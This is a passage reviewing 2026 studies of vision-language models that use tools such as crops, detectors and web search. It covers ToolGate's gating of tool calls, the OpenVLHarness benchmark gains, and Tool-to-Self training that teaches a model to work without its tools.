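Zhang and colleagues found that the gain from tools often doesn't make up for the loss that tool use itself causes when a problem contains related but irrelevant material, such as a question about muffins that also mentions twelve doughnuts on another table. On these problems, a model with tools does not necessarily beat the same model reasoning in plain text. G-STEP, a check they added that runs while the model is answering, recovered part of the loss.

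*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the immediate effect of 15,782 tool calls. Its agent, based on Qwen3-VL-30B, had tools for reading text, detecting and outlining objects, cropping, and estimating depth. The agent had to pick an answer just before and just after each call. The call changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9%. In the other 78.3%, the answer stayed the same. Some of those calls may still have helped, since a crop can become useful several steps later.

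Tools can do harm when the model trusts them too much. In a controlled test, Liu and colleagues took pictures that contained a certain object and inserted a false report that the detector had not found it. The model then gave an average probability of 0.142 that the object was visible, compared with 0.993 after a correct report. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradict the picture raised the average only to 0.461.

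ToolGate is a small program that estimates the probability that a tool call is worth running and blocks the call before it runs if the estimate is below 0.5. It bases the estimate on the text of the conversation so far, the proposed call and a few simple facts, such as whether the agent has already used the same tool. In training, a call counts as worthwhile only if it immediately corrected the answer and the final answer was also right.

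| Agent | Accuracy | Calls per question | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 70.8% | 2.73 | 100% |
| With ToolGate, trained on other benchmarks | 71.2% | 1.00 | 64% |
| With ToolGate, trained on the same benchmarks | 72.5% | 1.02 | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.2% | 1.34 | 100% |
| With ToolGate, trained on other benchmarks | 75.3% | 0.20 | 69% |

The main benefit is fewer tool calls. The larger model did no worse when ToolGate blocked about 85% of its calls, but the comparison didn't include a version with every call blocked, so it is unclear whether the remaining calls were needed. The smaller model reached 72.1% with a simpler gate that used only the tool's name, so most of its improvement came from blocking tools that rarely help.

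Asking the agent to judge its own tool calls did not work. When Liu and colleagues asked it to report whether each tool was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 60.0%.

A judgement from another model can help, but it again makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the tools. In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) added a note to each picture that a tool returned, on whether the picture was useful for the question. This raised Thyme's scores on six benchmarks by 0.9 to 3.1 points without retraining, but lowered another agent's scores on two of them. A much larger vision-language model wrote the notes, so some of the gain may come from that model's understanding of the pictures.

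### What search adds

Cropping enlarges something already in the picture, while a search can return facts that are in neither the picture nor the model. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests both by running one trained model, NTEP-8B, on the same questions with and without its tools, which let it crop a picture, search the web with text and search with an image. The first four tests below need outside information, and the last three ask about small details in large pictures.

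| Test | Without tools | With tools | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch | 14.6% | 63.7% | 50.3% | 1.2% |
| HR-MMSearch | 4.3% | 33.4% | 30.8% | 1.6% |
| InfoSeek | 25.6% | 56.8% | 34.6% | 3.4% |
| MAT-Search | 61.3% | 84.7% | 25.3% | 2.0% |
| V* | 86.9% | 90.6% | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 79.4% | 81.2% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 75.8% | 78.4% | 12.4% | 9.8% |

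Search made a very large difference and rarely did harm. The original Qwen3-VL-8B got only 11.1% on MMSearch without tools, so the training did not cause the low scores without search. Even GPT-5, a far more capable model, got 38.0% without tools. One MMSearch question, for example, requires the release date on the Nintendo Switch of a game shown in a picture, and a model that does not know the date cannot work it out by reasoning.

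On the last three tests, the model almost always used only the crop tool. It scored two to four points higher, but each gain could be due to chance. Long and colleagues had left cropping out of the training, so these results may understate how much the tool would help a model trained to use it.

Another of their comparisons shows how much the choice of baseline matters. An agent with only the search tools averaged 75.0% on the same three picture tests, and adding the crop tool raised this to 82.3%. That is 7.3 points above the search-only agent, but only 0.9 points above the original Qwen3-VL-8B, which averaged 81.4% with no tools. The crop tool may therefore mostly have offset the harm from searches that the questions did not need.

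### OpenVLHarness

The picture agents above mostly wrote simple code or cropped images. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) combined search with specialist vision models and got much larger gains. Its harness has nine tools, five of which are for examining pictures: zooming in, locating objects, reading text, estimating depth and working out camera movement. Three others search for text, images and web pages, and the last writes and runs Python.

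The harness converts each result into something the model can use, such as a picture with coloured outlines and a short list of positions. It also stores the exact data under a name, so the model never has to copy thousands of numbers from one call to the next. For example, to measure the distance to each cabinet in a photo, one call outlines the cabinets, another estimates the depth of every point, and a Python program averages the stored depths inside each outline.

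Zhou and colleagues tested this on 22 benchmarks. With GPT-6 Astra, scores rose on every benchmark, and the average went from 60.3 to 70.2.

| Benchmarks | GPT-6 Astra alone | With OpenVLHarness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and research (6) | 47.6 | 62.6 | 15.0 |
| Counting and locating objects (5) | 40.5 | 51.9 | 11.4 |
| General questions and visual illusions (6) | 76.9 | 84.4 | 7.5 |
| Spatial reasoning (5) | 75.2 | 80.4 | 5.2 |

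Search is again the most helpful tool. In the second group, the gains are mainly in locating objects precisely. On FSCD-LVIS, which requires a box around each object, Astra's score rose from 10.6 to 36.0. On CountQA, where the answer is just a number, it rose from 82.0 to 86.4. The much weaker Qwen3-VL-8B gained far more on CountQA, from 32.0 to 48.6. The best models therefore need less help with counting than with locating objects precisely.

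Access to good tools does not guarantee a higher score. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 34.2 on the 22 benchmarks without tools. Its average fell to 31.8 with OctoTools and 30.5 with Visual Sketchpad, two earlier harnesses, but rose to 45.4 with OpenVLHarness. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-6 Luna, scored 43.8, slightly below the 45.8 that the model scored on its own.

With Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the parts of the harness one at a time raised the score by 3.8 points for plain access to the tools, 3.4 for clearer descriptions and results, and 2.9 for the stored data and pictures. More than half of the gain came from how the harness presents and keeps the tools' results. On general questions, though, plain access alone lowered the score from 58.0 to 52.4.

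Extra reasoning did not make up for a lack of tools. Without tools, GPT-6 Luna's average rose only from 44.3 at its lowest reasoning setting to 48.0 at its highest. With OpenVLHarness, it reached 56.5 at the medium setting, for less than a third of the token cost of the highest setting without tools. The token costs exclude running the tools, which include other neural networks.

The main comparison also leaves out the specialist models' own scores. The Brown group could compare ViperGPT with BLIP-2 alone, but Zhou and colleagues do not show how well their object locator would do on FSCD-LVIS without a language model directing it. The gains are measured for the whole system, so the language model's share of them is unknown.

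### Learning to do without the tools

Practice with a tool can improve a model's own abilities. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research that attributed more than 70% of the gains from training with a crop tool to better performance without the tool. They wanted to find out which abilities a model can take over from its tools, and then teach those abilities deliberately.

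Vision-language models usually shrink large pictures before processing them. A crop tool works on the original, so it may recover details that the shrinking removed. Cui and colleagues tested for this by running the tool on the shrunken version instead. If the result still corrected the model's answer, the model already had the information, and the tool had only made it easier to use.

They then trained one copy of a model with tools and another without. Among questions for which the information had been available, the copy trained with tools learned to answer up to 19% without using them that the other copy could not answer. This share later fell to 14%. Among questions that depended on lost details, it stayed at about 2%, roughly the level of chance. Giving the model larger pictures removed most of the difference between the two kinds of question, which confirms that the missing detail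 was the obstacle.

Cui and colleagues' own method withdraws the tools gradually:

1. The model learns from examples in which a tool's result corrected its answer, and practises writing down that result itself.
2. Reinforcement learning begins with every tool call running normally.
3. Over 500 rounds of training, the software blocks more and more calls. When it blocks one, the model has to write what it thinks the tool would have returned and continue from that.
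4. The software still runs the tool out of the model's sight. The model earns reward for a correct answer and for a close match with the real result.

For example, the model might have to write the text on a small label itself instead of calling a text reader. By the end, its invented results had a similarity score of 0.783 to the real ones.

The finished 7-billion-parameter model answers without tools, 3.6 times as fast as with them. It averaged 74.3 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 70.8 for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point. The largest gain was on V*, where it scored 85.2 compared with 73.3. Ordinary training had lowered the V* score from the original model's 78.5, so about 5 of the 12 points only make up for that loss. Some agents that still used tools did better on V* and at reading text.

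This method cannot replace a web search or a calendar, because the model's input contains neither newly published facts nor today's date. It is better suited to the muffin question. If the muffins are clear in the picture the model receives, the model can learn to count them without a detector. If shrinking the picture has blurred them together, the model needs a larger picture or a crop.

### The errors of perception that remain

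Perception is still a common cause of wrong answers about pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about pictures, attributes 53% of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models to perception errors, such as missing a decisive detail or mistaking one object for another. It attributes only 5% to abstract reasoning and most of the rest to wrong guesses about things the picture implies but does not show.

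Counting is still especially hard for models in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about pictures. Eight models attempted each question three times, and every attempt failed on 61.8% of the counting questions, compared with 16.0% of all questions. These figures exclude GPT-6 Astra, which was added later.

A detector can help with such questions, but it has trouble with crowded pictures too. Zhou and colleagues used another model to diagnose the failures of OpenVLHarness with Qwen3-VL-8B. It attributed 75% of the failures in counting and locating objects to wrong tool results. In pictures with more than 25 objects, the detector often missed some or merged several into one.
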